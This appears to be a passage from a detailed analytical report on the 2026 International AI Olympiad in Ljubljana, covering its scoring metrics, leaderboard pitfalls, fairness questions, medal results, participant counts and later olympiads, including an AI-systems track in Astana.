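The triage classifier in Task 6 of the theory paper has a recall of 0.8 and, in real use, a precision of 0.55, so its F1 for urgent messages is about 0.65. The second measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has 1. Zindi's sample solution had an F1 of 0.780 and an AUC of 0.738, for a total of 0.763, which matches a weighting of 60% for F1 and 40% for AUC.

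The scoring measure used in Ljubljana is not known, which is a serious gap because the measure affects which model wins. If only 5% of children miss their dose, a model that predicts nobody will miss one is 95% accurate, but its recall and F1 are 0. A contestant who spent five hours improving accuracy in a contest scored by F1 could therefore finish far down the table.

UOI's report on the Ukrainian team gives four practical scores, between 68.54 and 98.97. They look like the output of a formula rather than marks a jury gave by hand, but this is only slight evidence. The formula can't be worked out from the scores, and it may have included a jury's marks.

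In its closing report, IRCAI praised the highest scorers for bringing practical solutions "closest to their answers in the theoretical round". IRCAI more likely meant that the best students did well in both exams than that the jury compared the two, because UOI's table adds two separate scores.

### Why chasing the leaderboard can backfire

The public leaderboard tempts contestants to keep whatever raises their score. Some of those gains are luck. If a model has a true accuracy *p*, its score on *n* randomly chosen cases typically differs from *p* by about

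√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model is right 80% of the time and the public leaderboard is based on 300 children, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points.

Suppose a contestant uploads predictions from 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest version will score about 84% on the public leaderboard. On the other 700 children, its expected score is still 80%. Real versions of a model share many of their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but in the same direction.

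The contestant may also discard a better model. Suppose one more version has a true accuracy of 82%. At least one of the 20 weaker versions will beat it on the public leaderboard about four times in five. A contestant who trusts the leaderboard will then choose a version that is, on average, two points worse in the final ranking. According to Polskie Radio, fractions of a point decided the top places in Ljubljana, so such a mistake could have seriously hurt a contestant's ranking.

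Unlimited uploads would allow an even cruder trick. A contestant could change the prediction for a single child and upload the file again. If the accuracy rises by a third of a percentage point (1/300), the new prediction is right. If it falls, the old one was right, and if it stays the same, the child is not among the 300. After 1,000 changes, the contestant would know all 300 public labels and could score 100% without training a model. The other 700 labels would still be secret, so the trick would not help in the final ranking.

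Limits on the number of uploads make this impractical. Hungary's rules for its next IAIO selection also penalize it. The committee of Magyar MI Diákolimpia can cancel a contestant's points for a task, or disqualify the contestant, for exploiting the scoring system or submitting meaningless output to gain points.

The usual remedy is to rely on the training data instead. In five-fold cross-validation, a contestant divides the 5,000 labelled records into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each child's record is therefore tested by a model that wasn't trained on it, and the typical error of the measured accuracy falls to about 0.6 points, a quarter of the leaderboard's. This takes five times as much computing, which is practical for a table of 5,000 rows but may not be for large images.

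Cross-validation, however, doesn't show whether a model will work on data that differ from the training data. If the training data come from cities and the test data from villages, a model can do well on all five parts and still fail in the contest. A public score far below the cross-validated one is then a warning. A sensible contestant uses the leaderboard to detect such problems and cross-validation to choose between similar models.

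The private leaderboard may not be final. Zindi's *AI4EAC Health Practice Challenge* (2026) closed on 27 March, but its ranking could still change during Zindi's review, which ran until 17 April. The Ljubljana jury had much less time to check code because it had to settle the results before the medal ceremony on the last day of a five-day event.

### Which tools could contestants use?

The rules on tools matter more in a practical exam than in a written one. A student with an AI assistant that can write and correct code may need only to describe the problem and choose between the results, so five hours is generous. Without an assistant, the student has to know the programming libraries and find every bug, which makes five hours tight.

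Other contests give some idea of the possible rules. For a challenge whose winning model might go into real use, Zindi allowed only open-source software, the supplied data and other publicly available data. Contestants could start from a pretrained model, one already trained on other data, if it was openly available to everyone. Zindi banned automated machine learning tools, which try many models and settings automatically. In contests scored on probabilities, it also asked for raw probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers so that the client could decide when to act. A clinic that can easily make phone calls might call every family with at least a 10% risk of missing a dose, while a clinic with a single nurse might call only those with at least a 50% risk.

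Unlike those rules, the Hungarian selection rules settle whether contestants may use AI assistants in the exam room. From autumn 2026, contestants in the practical part may use only approved websites and one AI model, which the organisers name in advance. They may not use other language models or code-completion services. They may bring books and notes, but must program in Python with approved packages. Software records their screens throughout, and the jury may question them about their solutions afterwards, which makes it harder to hand in code they don't understand.

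IOAI had a similar rule in 2025, when it gave contestants one small language model. IAIO may have chosen the same compromise, but the Hungarian rule is weak evidence of that because Hungary wrote it for its own students, months after the Ljubljana contest.

The computing power available to contestants in Ljubljana is also unknown. IOAI gave every contestant an identical machine and, through a platform called Bohrium, a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. If IRCAI let contestants bring their own computers, a student with a faster one could have tried more models in the same five hours. The advantage would have been small for a table with a few thousand rows, since an ordinary laptop can train a good model on it in seconds.

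### When a good average hides a bad result

VietNamNet reported that the problems dealt with model fairness, but did not say in which exam or how the jury measured it. The theory paper has no such task, so if the report is right, fairness must have come up in the Practical round. VietNamNet used almost the same words about the contest as a whole, so it may have been repeating a general description of the olympiad. Tribuna Învățământului quoted a similar description, which says that IAIO tests how contestants solve real-life ethical problems, but did not name who wrote it. Nam, who sat both exams, mentioned vaccines but not fairness.

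An invented example shows what a fairness problem about vaccines could look like. Two models predict who will miss a vaccination in a population of 900 city dwellers and 100 villagers:

| | Accuracy in the city | Accuracy in the villages | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Model B | 92% | 84% | 91.2% |

Model A is right about 855 of the 900 people in the city and 60 of the 100 in the villages. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but it is wrong about 40% of villagers and only 5% of city dwellers. Model B makes three more mistakes in total but 24 fewer in the villages. Most health services would probably prefer Model B, but a leaderboard based on overall accuracy puts Model A first.

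The contest could instead rank models by their accuracy in the group where they do worst. Model B would then win by 84 to 60. But scores for small groups are noisy. If the public leaderboard used 30% of the test data, it would include only about 30 villagers, and Model A's score for them would typically be off by 9 points. Contestants who tuned their models to that score would be fitting them to noise even more than usual.

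Fairness can also mean flagging both groups equally often, which may conflict with equal accuracy. Suppose 10% of the city dwellers and 30% of the villagers will miss their next dose. A perfect model makes no errors in either group, yet it flags villagers at three times the rate. Few people would object if a flag led to a helpful phone call, but if it led to a fine, villagers might reasonably ask whether they miss doses because the clinic is too far away. Forcing the model to flag both groups at the same rate would introduce errors. A task on "model fairness" therefore has to specify the kind of fairness, or ask the students to choose one and defend it.

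### How many points depended on ethics?

IRCAI had promised to test ethical understanding, and during the contest it encouraged students to develop solutions that were "fair, inclusive, unbiased and accountable". The table shows how many marks had an ethical or social subject:

| Part of the contest | Ethical or social subject | Marks | What earned the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, Task 3 | Protecting personal data | 3 of 62 | Knowing how privacy affects a model's performance |
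| Theory, Task 6, part 2 | Sorting urgent health messages | 5 of 62 | Calculating precision and explaining why it changes |
| Theory, Task 6, part 3 | The cost of mistakes in that system | 3 of 62 | Explaining why the most accurate rule can cost more |
| Rest of the theory paper | None | 51 of 62 | Mathematics and knowledge of machine learning |
| Practical round | Vaccines | Unknown | Predictions, probably |

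On a strict count, none of the 62 theory marks were for fairness between groups. Counting every question with an ethical or social setting, which is generous, gives 11 marks, or 18% of the paper. That is about 9% of the total score, since the two exams seem to have had equal weight. A student could have earned all 11 marks without making an ethical judgement, although the last three required understanding that some mistakes hurt people more than others.

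Fairness could have counted for anything from none to all of the Practical round's score. If Zindi ranked the models by an ordinary measure such as F1, students lost no points for ignoring fairness. If the organisers scored each group separately, fairness could have decided medals. The first possibility is more likely, because ordinary measures are standard on Zindi and IRCAI would have had good reason to advertise a fairness score.

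Ethics is hard to test in an exam that a computer marks, but organisers can add a part for people to judge. In the banking contest with the 30% leaderboard, Zindi offered a separate award to teams that explained how their model could work in a real bank. The Ljubljana jury was already reading proofs from every contestant, so it could also have read a page from each on who their vaccine model fails and what a clinic should do about it.

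## Who won, how scores were counted and how many took part

The jury gave 9 gold, 15 silver and 24 bronze medals, and 14 honourable mentions. Tanja Fajon, Slovenia's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, presented the medals at the closing ceremony on 27 February. John Shawe-Taylor, IAIO's president, and the two competition directors handed them out with her, according to the University of Bucharest.

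The ceremony also included a talk by Adrian Mladenić Grobelnik, an AI researcher, on using large language models to automate scientific discovery. In his speech, Shawe-Taylor recalled that UNESCO was founded 80 years earlier to build peace in the minds of the young, and said he hoped the olympiad had helped its contestants understand one another. IRCAI reported that, outside the exams, the contestants explored Ljubljana and visited Center Noordung, a space centre in the Slovenian town of Vitanje.

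The Romanian team also visited its country's embassy and met the foreign minister, Oana Țoiu. Tribuna Învățământului quoted her as saying that the students had talked about the joy of hard exercises and about teamwork. Both exams were individual, however.

### The nine gold medallists

| Place | Medallist | Country | Evidence for the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anango Prabhat | Great Britain | Reported |
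| 2 | Bryan Zhu | Canada | Second in IRCAI's top three |
| 3 | Muyang Hou | China | Third in IRCAI's top three |
| 4 | Victor Coen | New Zealand | Inferred |
| 5 | Dawid Kot | Poland | Reported |
| 6 | Kseniia Strelbytska | Ukraine | Reported |
| 7 | Xingzhi Lu | Great Britain | Reported |
| 8 | Jianxu Chen | China | Inferred |
| 9 | Dale Liu | United States | Inferred |

IRCAI named Prabhat, Zhu and Hou as the top three but gave no places for the other six. It listed them in the order Liu, Chen, Lu, Strelbytska, Kot, Coen, but national reports show that this is not their ranking. Imperial College London puts Lu seventh, UOI puts Strelbytska sixth, and Polskie Radio puts Kot fifth.

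Those are the places the three would have if IRCAI had listed the six from ninth up to fourth, perhaps because the presenter called them to the stage in that order. A random order would put all three in the right position in only one of 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 cases. Coen was therefore probably fourth, Chen eighth and Liu ninth.

Brest Lenarčič of Slovenia had won in Riyadh, but Slovenia did not win a gold medal at home. On the day of the ceremony, Kot also received confirmation that he had qualified for the final of Poland's informatics olympiad.

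### Results by country

| Team | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Rest of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| China and Macau (two teams) | 2 | 1 | 0 | Three honourable mentions, two students without an award |
| Ukraine | 1 | 2 | 1 | All four won medals |
| Poland | 1 | 0 | 3 | All four won medals |
| Vietnam | 0 | 2 | 1 | One student without a medal |
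| Romania | 0 | 1 | 2 | One student in 57th place |
| Hungary | 0 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Krzysztof Rojek, Antoni Kamiński and Michał Karp won Poland's three bronzes. Pham Nguyen Dang Huy and Tran Thuan Hieu won Vietnam's two silvers, and Le Ky Nam won its bronze, VietNamNet reported. For Romania, David Tache won silver, and Alexandru-Dumitru Ardelean and Rareș-Ștefan Stanciu won bronze.

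Mainland China and Macau each entered a team of four for the first time, and together they won two gold medals and one silver, according to GMT8 Press' *The Chinese Macau team won two gold and one silver medal* (2026). The article's headline credits all three medals to Macau, but IRCAI lists both gold medallists under China. They were probably on the mainland team, unless IRCAI counted Macau's students as Chinese. Neither source names the silver medallist.

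IRCAI named all nine gold medallists, and none was Hungarian. Whether Hungary won silver or bronze is unknown. The university ELTE hosts the theory paper and Magyar MI Diákolimpia's *Versenyszabályzat Téli Országos Válogató* (2026), but the latter contains the rules for choosing Hungary's next team and no results from Ljubljana.

The table and the golds for Canada, the United States and New Zealand together account for 22 of the 48 medals. The remaining 9 silvers and 17 bronzes went to students whose names don't appear in IRCAI's closing report or these team reports. Some of those students may well be British or American, so the table can't serve as a ranking of countries.

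The contest was individual, and any ranking of teams would depend on how much weight golds get. Imperial College London places Great Britain "among the top-performing nations" alongside China, which is true if only golds count. Among single teams with complete results in the table, Ukraine and Poland won the most medals. With three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze, Ukraine's four students earned 8 points and Poland's 6. China and Macau also earned 8, but with eight students.

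### How two exams became one score

IRCAI did not explain in its closing report how the jury combined the two exams. UOI, however, published the scores of the four Ukrainians in two columns, headed A and B, with a total:

| Place | Contestant | A | B | Total | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Kseniia Strelbytska | 83.87 | 98.97 | 182.84 | Gold |
| 13 | Rostyslav Yabchenko | 70.97 | 96.52 | 167.49 | Silver |
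| 24 | Vladyslav Khalin | 77.42 | 72.57 | 149.99 | Silver |
| 26 | Roman Mielamud | 79.03 | 68.54 | 147.57 | Bronze |

In every row, A plus B equals the total, so the jury seems to have simply added two scores. UOI does not say which column belongs to which exam, but the theory paper makes it possible to find out. The paper carries 62 marks. If column A is the theory score as a percentage, then 62 × A / 100 should be a whole number for every contestant, apart from rounding:

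- Strelbytska: 62 × 0.8387 = 52.00 marks
- Yabchenko: 62 × 0.7097 = 44.00 marks
- Khalin: 62 × 0.7742 = 48.00 marks
- Mielamud: 62 × 0.7903 = 49.00 marks

All four scores in column A correspond to a whole number of marks out of 62. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 63 of the 10,001 possible scores from 0.00 to 100.00 do, and four scores picked at random would all do so only about once in 600 million tries. The scores in column B don't fit. Strelbytska's 98.97, for example, would be 61.36 marks. The A scores alone would also fit a 31-mark paper on which the jury gave half marks, but the real paper has 62 marks. Identifying A as the theory score is still an inference, though a very safe one.

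Kot's result supports the idea that both exams had a maximum of 100 points. Polskie Radio gave his score as 91.7, about half of the 182.84 that Strelbytska scored one place below him. This can't be his theory score, because 56 marks would give 90.3% and 57 would give 91.9%. If it is the average of his two exam scores, his total was about 183.4, just above hers. In that case, if neither exam was worth more than 100 points, he must have scored at least 83.3 on each, which means at least 52 marks on the theory paper.

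Judging by the formula, Le Ky Nam, a 14-year-old who won bronze, largely made up in the practical exam for running out of time in the theory exam. He left out two theory tasks, so he had at most 42 marks, or 67.74 points. He would have needed 82.25 on the practical exam to reach Khalin's 149.99, the lowest total that won silver. Since he narrowly missed silver, his practical score was probably about 80 or higher, clearly better than Khalin's or Mielamud's.

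#### Equal weights, unequal influence

The two exams have equal weight because each is scored out of 100 and the scores are added, but the exam with more widely spread scores has more influence on the ranking. The Ukrainians' theory scores span 13 points and their practical scores span 30, so the practical exam determined their order. Strelbytska had the best practical score, followed by Yabchenko, Khalin and Mielamud, and they finished in that order overall.

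The four contestants would have ranked differently on theory alone. Yabchenko had the lowest theory score, 44 marks, but his 96.52 on the practical exam lifted him to 13th place. Mielamud scored five more marks in theory but finished 13 places lower. Mielamud was 8.06 points ahead in theory and 27.98 behind in practice, so theory would have had to count for more than about 78% of the total (27.98 / (8.06 + 27.98) = 0.776) for Mielamud to overtake Yabchenko.

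The theory paper had little effect on how these four students ranked, even though the University of Bucharest singles out IAIO for testing theory as well as practice. Four students from one country are too few to show that the practical exam mattered more for the whole field. Theory scores may have varied much more among weaker contestants, some of whom perhaps couldn't start the proofs.

### The line between silver and bronze

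There were 9 golds and 15 silvers, so the last silver should have gone to the contestant in 24th place. Khalin came 24th and won silver with 149.99 points, so that was the silver cutoff. Mielamud came 26th and won bronze with 147.57 points. UOI does not give the name or score of the contestant in 25th place, who must have scored between the two and also won bronze.

The two Ukrainians were 2.42 points apart. One mark on the theory paper was worth 100/62, or 1.61 points, so one more mark would have left Mielamud just behind Khalin, at 149.18. Two more would have taken him to 150.80, ahead of both Khalin and the contestant in 25th place, and the teammates would have swapped medals if the jury had still awarded 15 silvers. Each of the first three theory tasks was worth three marks, so one multiple-choice answer could have made that difference.

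Such a small gap is weak evidence of who is better at AI. Mielamud later won the European AI olympiad ahead of 93 others, UOI reported.

Small differences also explain why team leaders argued about marks. Between 13th and 24th place, the totals fell by 17.5 points, an average of 1.59 points per place. One theory mark was therefore worth about one place in that part of the table, so a leader who won an argument about one step in a proof could move a student past a rival.

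IRCAI's closing report does not describe how the jury handled such disputes. In Hungary's selection for the next IAIO, only a contestant's teacher can appeal, and the deadline is 8 a.m. on the next working day. Re-marking can raise or lower the score, and the committee can re-mark everyone's work if it sees a reason to.

The gold cutoff is less certain. The ninth-placed contestant won gold with a total between Yabchenko's 167.49 and Strelbytska's 182.84. Narrowing this range would require the other gold medallists' scores.

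For bronze, not even a range is available, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the totals of 95 contestants followed a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with most values near the average. The curve that fits the totals in 6th and 24th place has an average of about 125 points and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 37. It predicts 166.0 points for 13th place and 147.5 for 26th. The actual totals were 167.49 and 147.57, so the curve fits well in this part of the table.

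The last bronze medallist was presumably 48th, the middle of a field of 95. On this curve, the middle contestant has about 125 points out of 200, an average of 62 or 63 per exam. The estimate could be well off, because it is based only on scores from the top 26 places. If many contestants did very badly, for instance, the middle score would be lower than the curve suggests.

### How many students took part?

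Published contestant counts range from 95 to more than 120. The table also shows the maximum number of students for each number of countries, at four per country, and the share of students who would have won one of the 48 medals.

| Source | Students | Countries | Maximum at four per country | Share with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCAI, before the contest | 102 | 26 | 104 | 47.1% |
| IRCAI, closing report | 98 | 24 | 96 | 49.0% |
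| UOI, VietNamNet, GMT8 Press | 95 | 24 | 96 | 50.5% |
| University of Bucharest | 95 | 25 | 100 | 50.5% |
| Tribuna Învățământului | Over 120 | 38 | 152 | Under 40% |

IRCAI published the first figure eleven days before the contest, so it was a forecast. If two of the 26 teams stayed away, that alone could account for a drop of seven or eight students.

The figure of 98 is worth taking seriously because it comes from the organiser and dates from after the contest. But it doesn't fit IRCAI's count of 24 countries, since 24 teams of four make only 96 students. Slovenia may have entered extra students as the host, IRCAI may have counted Macau's students without counting Macau as a country, or the total may include a few students who registered but did not sit both exams. Báo Đồng Tháp's *Vietnamese student secures silver at International AI Olympiad* (2026) also gives 98 students from 24 countries,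 but it appeared nine days after IRCAI's report and probably relied on it, directly or indirectly.

The best-supported figure for the number of participants is 95. Reports from Ukraine, Romania, Vietnam, Poland and China all give it, and GMT8 Press published it on 28 February, three days before IRCAI published its figure of 98. These reports may not be independent, because all of them could come from one announcement at the ceremony. However, UOI links to the full results next to its own table, so its 95 may be the number of names in the ranking.

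The medal counts also suggest that there were 95 students rather than 98. The jury gave 24 golds and silvers combined and 48 medals in all, exactly the minimums that IOAI's medal rule sets for 95 students. For 98, the minimums would be 25 and 49. This assumes that IAIO follows the same rule. If its rule were that *at most* half may win a medal, 48 medals would be allowed for 98 students but would be one too many for 95.

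Most reports say 24 countries took part. The Romanian figure of 25 may come from counting Macau differently, but that explanation is less likely because GMT8 Press's 24 covers "countries and regions" and should already include Macau.

Tribuna Învățământului's figure of more than 120 students from 38 countries is almost certainly wrong. It is higher than even IRCAI's forecast, and the article gives no source for it. Counting the adults doesn't explain it either, because adding the 50 mentors and team members IRCAI reported would bring the total to 148.

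Of the 95 contestants, 9 won gold (9.5%), 15 won silver (15.8%) and 24 won bronze (25.3%). This is close to the usual ratio of one to two to three, which would have meant 8 golds and 16 silvers. The jury may have given a ninth gold because eighth and ninth place were too close to separate fairly.

With the 14 honourable mentions included, 65% of students received an award. If the mentions had gone to the next 14 contestants in the ranking, in places 49 to 62, Romania's Alexandru Lensu would have received one for finishing 57th. The University of Bucharest reported his place but no honourable mention. The university may have omitted a mention he received, or the jury may have used another criterion, such as an excellent result in one of the two exams.

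## What followed, from March to December 2026

### Two university places

Anango Prabhat, the winner in Ljubljana, was due to start a degree in mathematics and AI at MIT in autumn 2026 and hopes to become an AI researcher. IRCAI gave him as its example of how the olympiad had become "a launching pad" for young talents. It published this on 3 March, four days after the medal ceremony and before MIT normally sends out its main round of decisions in mid-March. Prabhat therefore probably had an offer from the early round in December, before he travelled to Slovenia, so his gold medal is unlikely to have helped him get in.

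A similar claim about Tran Thuan Hieu, one of Vietnam's two silver medallists, is harder to judge. On 12 March, Báo Đồng Tháp reported that his success in Ljubljana had "enabled" him to receive a full scholarship from the University of Chicago, worth about 12 billion dong (a little under half a million US dollars). The newspaper gave no evidence for the connection, and he had won the medal only thirteen days earlier.

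Hieu's own account points to other causes. He told VietNamNet that grades and awards alone might not have made him stand out enough for a full scholarship. He wrote nearly 300 essay drafts and threw away about 90%. His projects included using AI to recognise sign language and teaching hearing-impaired children to code. He also scored a near-perfect 1570 on the SAT and had won Vietnam's AI championship in 2025.

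The dates also make the newspaper's version unlikely. Hieu reread his essay two months after sending it, and Chicago's last regular deadline usually falls in early January, about seven weeks before the olympiad, so the silver medal cannot have been in his original application. He could have mentioned his place on the national team or sent the university an update after the contest, but neither newspaper reported that he did. They also didn't give the date of the offer, which may have come before the medal. At least one other student from Hanoi, Nguyen Minh Nhat Van, won a full Chicago scholarship without being on the Ljubljana team, according to VietNamNet.

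A better test of what a medal is worth would compare students who just won one with students who just missed one. The contestants in 48th and 49th place were probably almost equally able, but only one of them can put a medal on an application. If, over many editions, students just above the medal cutoff got clearly better offers than those just below it, the medal would be the most likely reason. A single edition with 95 contestants is far too small for this comparison.

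### How much does one result reveal?

All four members of Poland's Ljubljana team had competed at IOAI in Beijing half a year earlier. The University of Warsaw reported that Krzysztof Rojek had the highest individual score there among more than 280 participants. He won bronze in Ljubljana, so at least 24 of the 95 contestants finished ahead of him. Antoni Kamiński, the only one of the eight Poles in Beijing without an individual medal, also won bronze in Ljubljana.

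| Contestant | Beijing IOAI, August 2025 | Ljubljana IAIO, February 2026 | European olympiad, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krzysztof Rojek, Poland | 1st, gold | Bronze | Not known |
| Dawid Kot, Poland | Gold | 5th, gold | Not known |
| Michał Karp, Poland | Silver | Bronze | Not known |
| Antoni Kamiński, Poland | No individual medal | Bronze | Not known |
| Rostyslav Yabchenko, Ukraine | Competed | 13th, silver | Gold |
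| Roman Mielamud, Ukraine | Competed | 26th, bronze | 1st, gold |

A rough calculation shows how surprising Rojek's bronze was. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, the best of 280 contestants is typically about 2.85 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between results in the two contests is *r*, the same person's expected score in the second contest is *r* × 2.85 standard deviations above the average, and the typical deviation from that expectation is √(1 − *r*²). Silver in Ljubljana went to the top 24 of 95, so it required a score about 0.67 standard deviations above the average.

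The Beijing winner would have a 3% chance of missing silver with a correlation of 0.7, and a 19% chance with a correlation of 0.5. Scores on the two exams of the 2026 chemistry olympiad had a correlation of 0.72, but students sit those exams within days of each other. The correlation may well be lower between two AI contests held half a year apart, only one of which has a theory paper. The calculation also assumes that the two fields were equally strong. If the average contestant was better in Ljubljana than in Beijing, Rojek's result is even less surprising.

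People notice Rojek's case because it is odd. If ten students as strong as he was entered a second olympiad, each with a 3% chance of missing silver, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them missed it, and that student would get the attention. Kot won gold both times, which is equally good evidence but a less interesting story.

Mielamud, by contrast, improved. In Ljubljana he finished 13 places behind his teammate Yabchenko, mainly because of a weaker practical exam. In July he won the European olympiad in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, beating Yabchenko among others. He had five more months to prepare, and both the tasks and the field were different. Kseniia Strelbytska, Ukraine's gold medallist in Ljubljana, was not on the team for Cluj-Napoca, and five of the other eight gold medallists represented countries outside Europe, so most of them were probably absent too.

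Results can change this much even within one series. Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan won bronze at IOAI in Beijing, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan ranks among the global leaders at the Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* reports that he came second in the world a year later in Astana. His teammate Sultanbi Isatai won gold both years. Phan Dinh Triet, a student from Da Nang, Vietnam, won gold at the Asia-Pacific AI olympiad in June, although he had not stood out on his team in earlier contests, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Từ cậu học trò không nổi bật đến huy chương vàng Olympic* (2026). VNA's *Vietnam wins seven medals at 3rd International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* lists him among the bronze medallists in Astana.

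It is not clear which Ljubljana contestants went on to Astana. All eight Poles in Astana won gold or silver, but Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) lists only their home cities. These include the cities where Rojek, Kot and Karp went to school, so those three may have been on the team. Kamiński probably was not, because he went to school in Łódź, which is not listed. IOAI reported that a Bryan Zhu won bronze for the United States in Beijing, and a student of the same name came second for Canada in Ljubljana, but they may be two different people.

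A handful of cases like these can't establish how reliable an olympiad is, but they suggest that a medal is good evidence that a student belongs to a strong group and poor evidence of their rank within it. Rojek would have been the best young AI student in the world by the Beijing ranking, and Prabhat by the Ljubljana ranking.

### A European olympiad on the IAIO model

The olympiad that Mielamud won took place from 14 to 19 July and was the first of its kind. It had 94 contestants from 24 countries, making it almost the same size as the Ljubljana olympiad. UOI's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026) says that the July olympiad followed IAIO standards but doesn't say what those standards require. If they include a theory paper, the University of Bucharest's claim after Ljubljana that IAIO was the only international AI olympiad with one is no longer true.

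The new contest's name is also confusing. UOI calls it both the European and the Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, and describes it as the "younger sister" of the Central European informatics olympiad. The Kazakh press calls it EUROAI. IOAI plans its own European olympiad in Serbia in 2027, so students who report a medal from "the European AI olympiad" will soon have to specify which contest they mean.

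Kazakhstan's team also won gold in Cluj-Napoca, so the field was not limited to Central Europe. DKNews.kz's *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* describes the event as an important test before the contest in Astana, which began two weeks later. Teams may prepare differently for a rehearsal than for their main contest of the season, which is another reason to be careful with comparisons.

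Ukraine came second in the team ranking, and two Ukrainians, Melisa Galiba and Anton Tsypko, won seats on the new olympiad's board. The two Romanians who won IAIO committee seats in Ljubljana, Chris Luntraru and Carla Crivoi, will serve for three years, according to the University of Bucharest. Their terms will cover the 2027 edition and, if IAIO becomes annual, at least one more.

### Five times as many students in Astana

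The Astana IOAI, held from 2 to 8 August, was about five times the size of the Ljubljana olympiad. Nguyen and Nguyen reported 471 students in the individual contest and 108 national and territorial teams in *7 Vietnamese students win medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026). TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 473 students from 108 countries, while Polskie Radio reported 103 countries and territories. The previous year's olympiad in Beijing drew students from 61 countries and territories.

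The jury awarded 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes. These figures are too low for a field of 471 under IOAI's 2025 rules, which guarantee a medal to at least half the contestants, but they exactly match the minimums for a field of 439 or 440. The difference may be about 30 students who took part in GAITE, a programme for countries with little olympiad experience, which IOAI treats as a separate competition. Alternatively, the jury may have changed the rule.

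A high place is more impressive in a larger field, but an olympiad with more contestants is not necessarily harder to win. The difficulty of winning gold depends on how many very strong students enter. Most of the additional students came from countries new to IOAI, and a beginner in 400th place has little effect on who wins gold. However, Poland, Vietnam and Kazakhstan each had eight contestants in Astana, twice the limit in Ljubljana, so more of their best students could take part.

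### AI systems sit the students' exam

In Astana, IOAI ran a separate contest in which AI systems worked on the students' tasks. IOAI's *AI Model Track* defines a system as a model together with the software that lets it write and run code.

1. An organisation could enter up to three systems. The first was free, and each further one cost €25,000. Sponsors could enter two for free.
2. At the start of each student session, the systems received the same tasks as the students. A person could start a system with a short prompt supplied by IOAI, and give it another if it stopped, but could not correct or improve its work.
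3. The system sent its code to Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, which ran it on a standard machine with one graphics processor. It could do this up to 50 times per task.
4. Within a day of each session, the organisation learned how its system ranked. It then had 48 hours to decide whether to appear under its own name or a pseudonym.
5. Organisations that wanted an award had to give the jury a confidential log of everything the system had done.

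Entrants had to declare whether their system had used the internet, multiple agents or private tools, and were expected to publish its running time and cost. Each system also had to write a short technical report on every task. Under IOAI's published rules, models unavailable to the public were ranked but could not win an award, because the jury could not reproduce their results.

IOAI said in July that "several major AI labs" had expressed interest, but named none. Registration closed on 15 July according to the rules and on 27 July according to the website. Companies may have needed the extra time for legal review, which the website mentions.

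Under the rules, the official ranking was due within six weeks of the contest, by about 19 September. On 4 December, IOAI's front page advertised the next olympiad and photographs from Astana, but no results from the AI track. IOAI does not seem to have published a list of entrants either. The track has therefore so far added nothing to what is known about how AI systems do on these tasks.

Even a published ranking would not show how the AI systems compared with the students. IOAI planned to score each system relative to the best AI system on the task and to publish percentiles, not the underlying scores. Suppose three systems classify 95%, 93% and 90% of cases correctly, and the best student reaches 85%. The ranking would be the same if the systems reached only 65%, 63% and 60%, although the student would then have beaten all three. IOAI reserved any comparison with the students for itself,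 "in bounded form".

Pseudonyms would also give too good an impression of the field to a reader who looked only at the named systems. Organisations could hide their names after seeing their scores, and those with poor scores had the most reason to. They could not withdraw after a bad result, so the full ranking still includes the poor scores.

Under the rules, a computer scores each attempt, so an AI system can write a solution, read its score and try again without human help. The Practical round in Ljubljana probably worked similarly, since Zindi's contests usually do. In exams of this kind, whether a score measures the student or the software depends on the organisers' rules on AI tools and how well they enforce them.

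It is unclear whether anyone has tested AI models on the Ljubljana papers. An outsider could not easily do so for the Practical round, because its task and data do not seem to be public. The theory paper is public, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably get nearly full marks on it, since most of its tasks stay close to textbooks and well-known papers. The theory paper itself may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorization.

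Marking would also be difficult, because the question paper has no marking scheme. For example, a model that pointed out the gap in Task 4 and proved only a corrected version of the inequality would deserve full marks, but a marker looking for the expected proof might not give them.

### Da Nang in 2027

The third IAIO is scheduled for 25 February to 2 March 2027 in Da Nang, on Vietnam's central coast. VOV's *Vietnam to host International AI Olympiad 2027 for first time* (2026) reports that the organisers expect around 300 delegates from more than 40 countries and territories. If they are right, the number of countries will grow by at least two thirds.

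The figure of 300 delegates includes adults, so it is not comparable with the 95 contestants in Ljubljana. IRCAI counted 98 students and 50 mentors and team members there. The same ratio in Da Nang would mean about 200 students, while 41 teams of four would make 164. The organisers therefore seem to expect between 160 and 200 contestants, roughly twice as many as in Ljubljana but well under half as many as in Astana.

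Such forecasts tend to be a little high. IRCAI's forecast for Ljubljana was about seven students too high, and IOAI expected 500 in Astana and got 471. The forecast for Da Nang dates from July, seven months before the event, when many countries had presumably not yet decided whether to send a team.

According to VOV, Vietnam's three medals in Ljubljana helped the research institute RIVA bring the contest to the country. The medals may have strengthened the case, but IRCAI named Vietnam as the next host only four days after the ceremony. An institute would normally need much longer to discuss money and venues before taking on an international olympiad.

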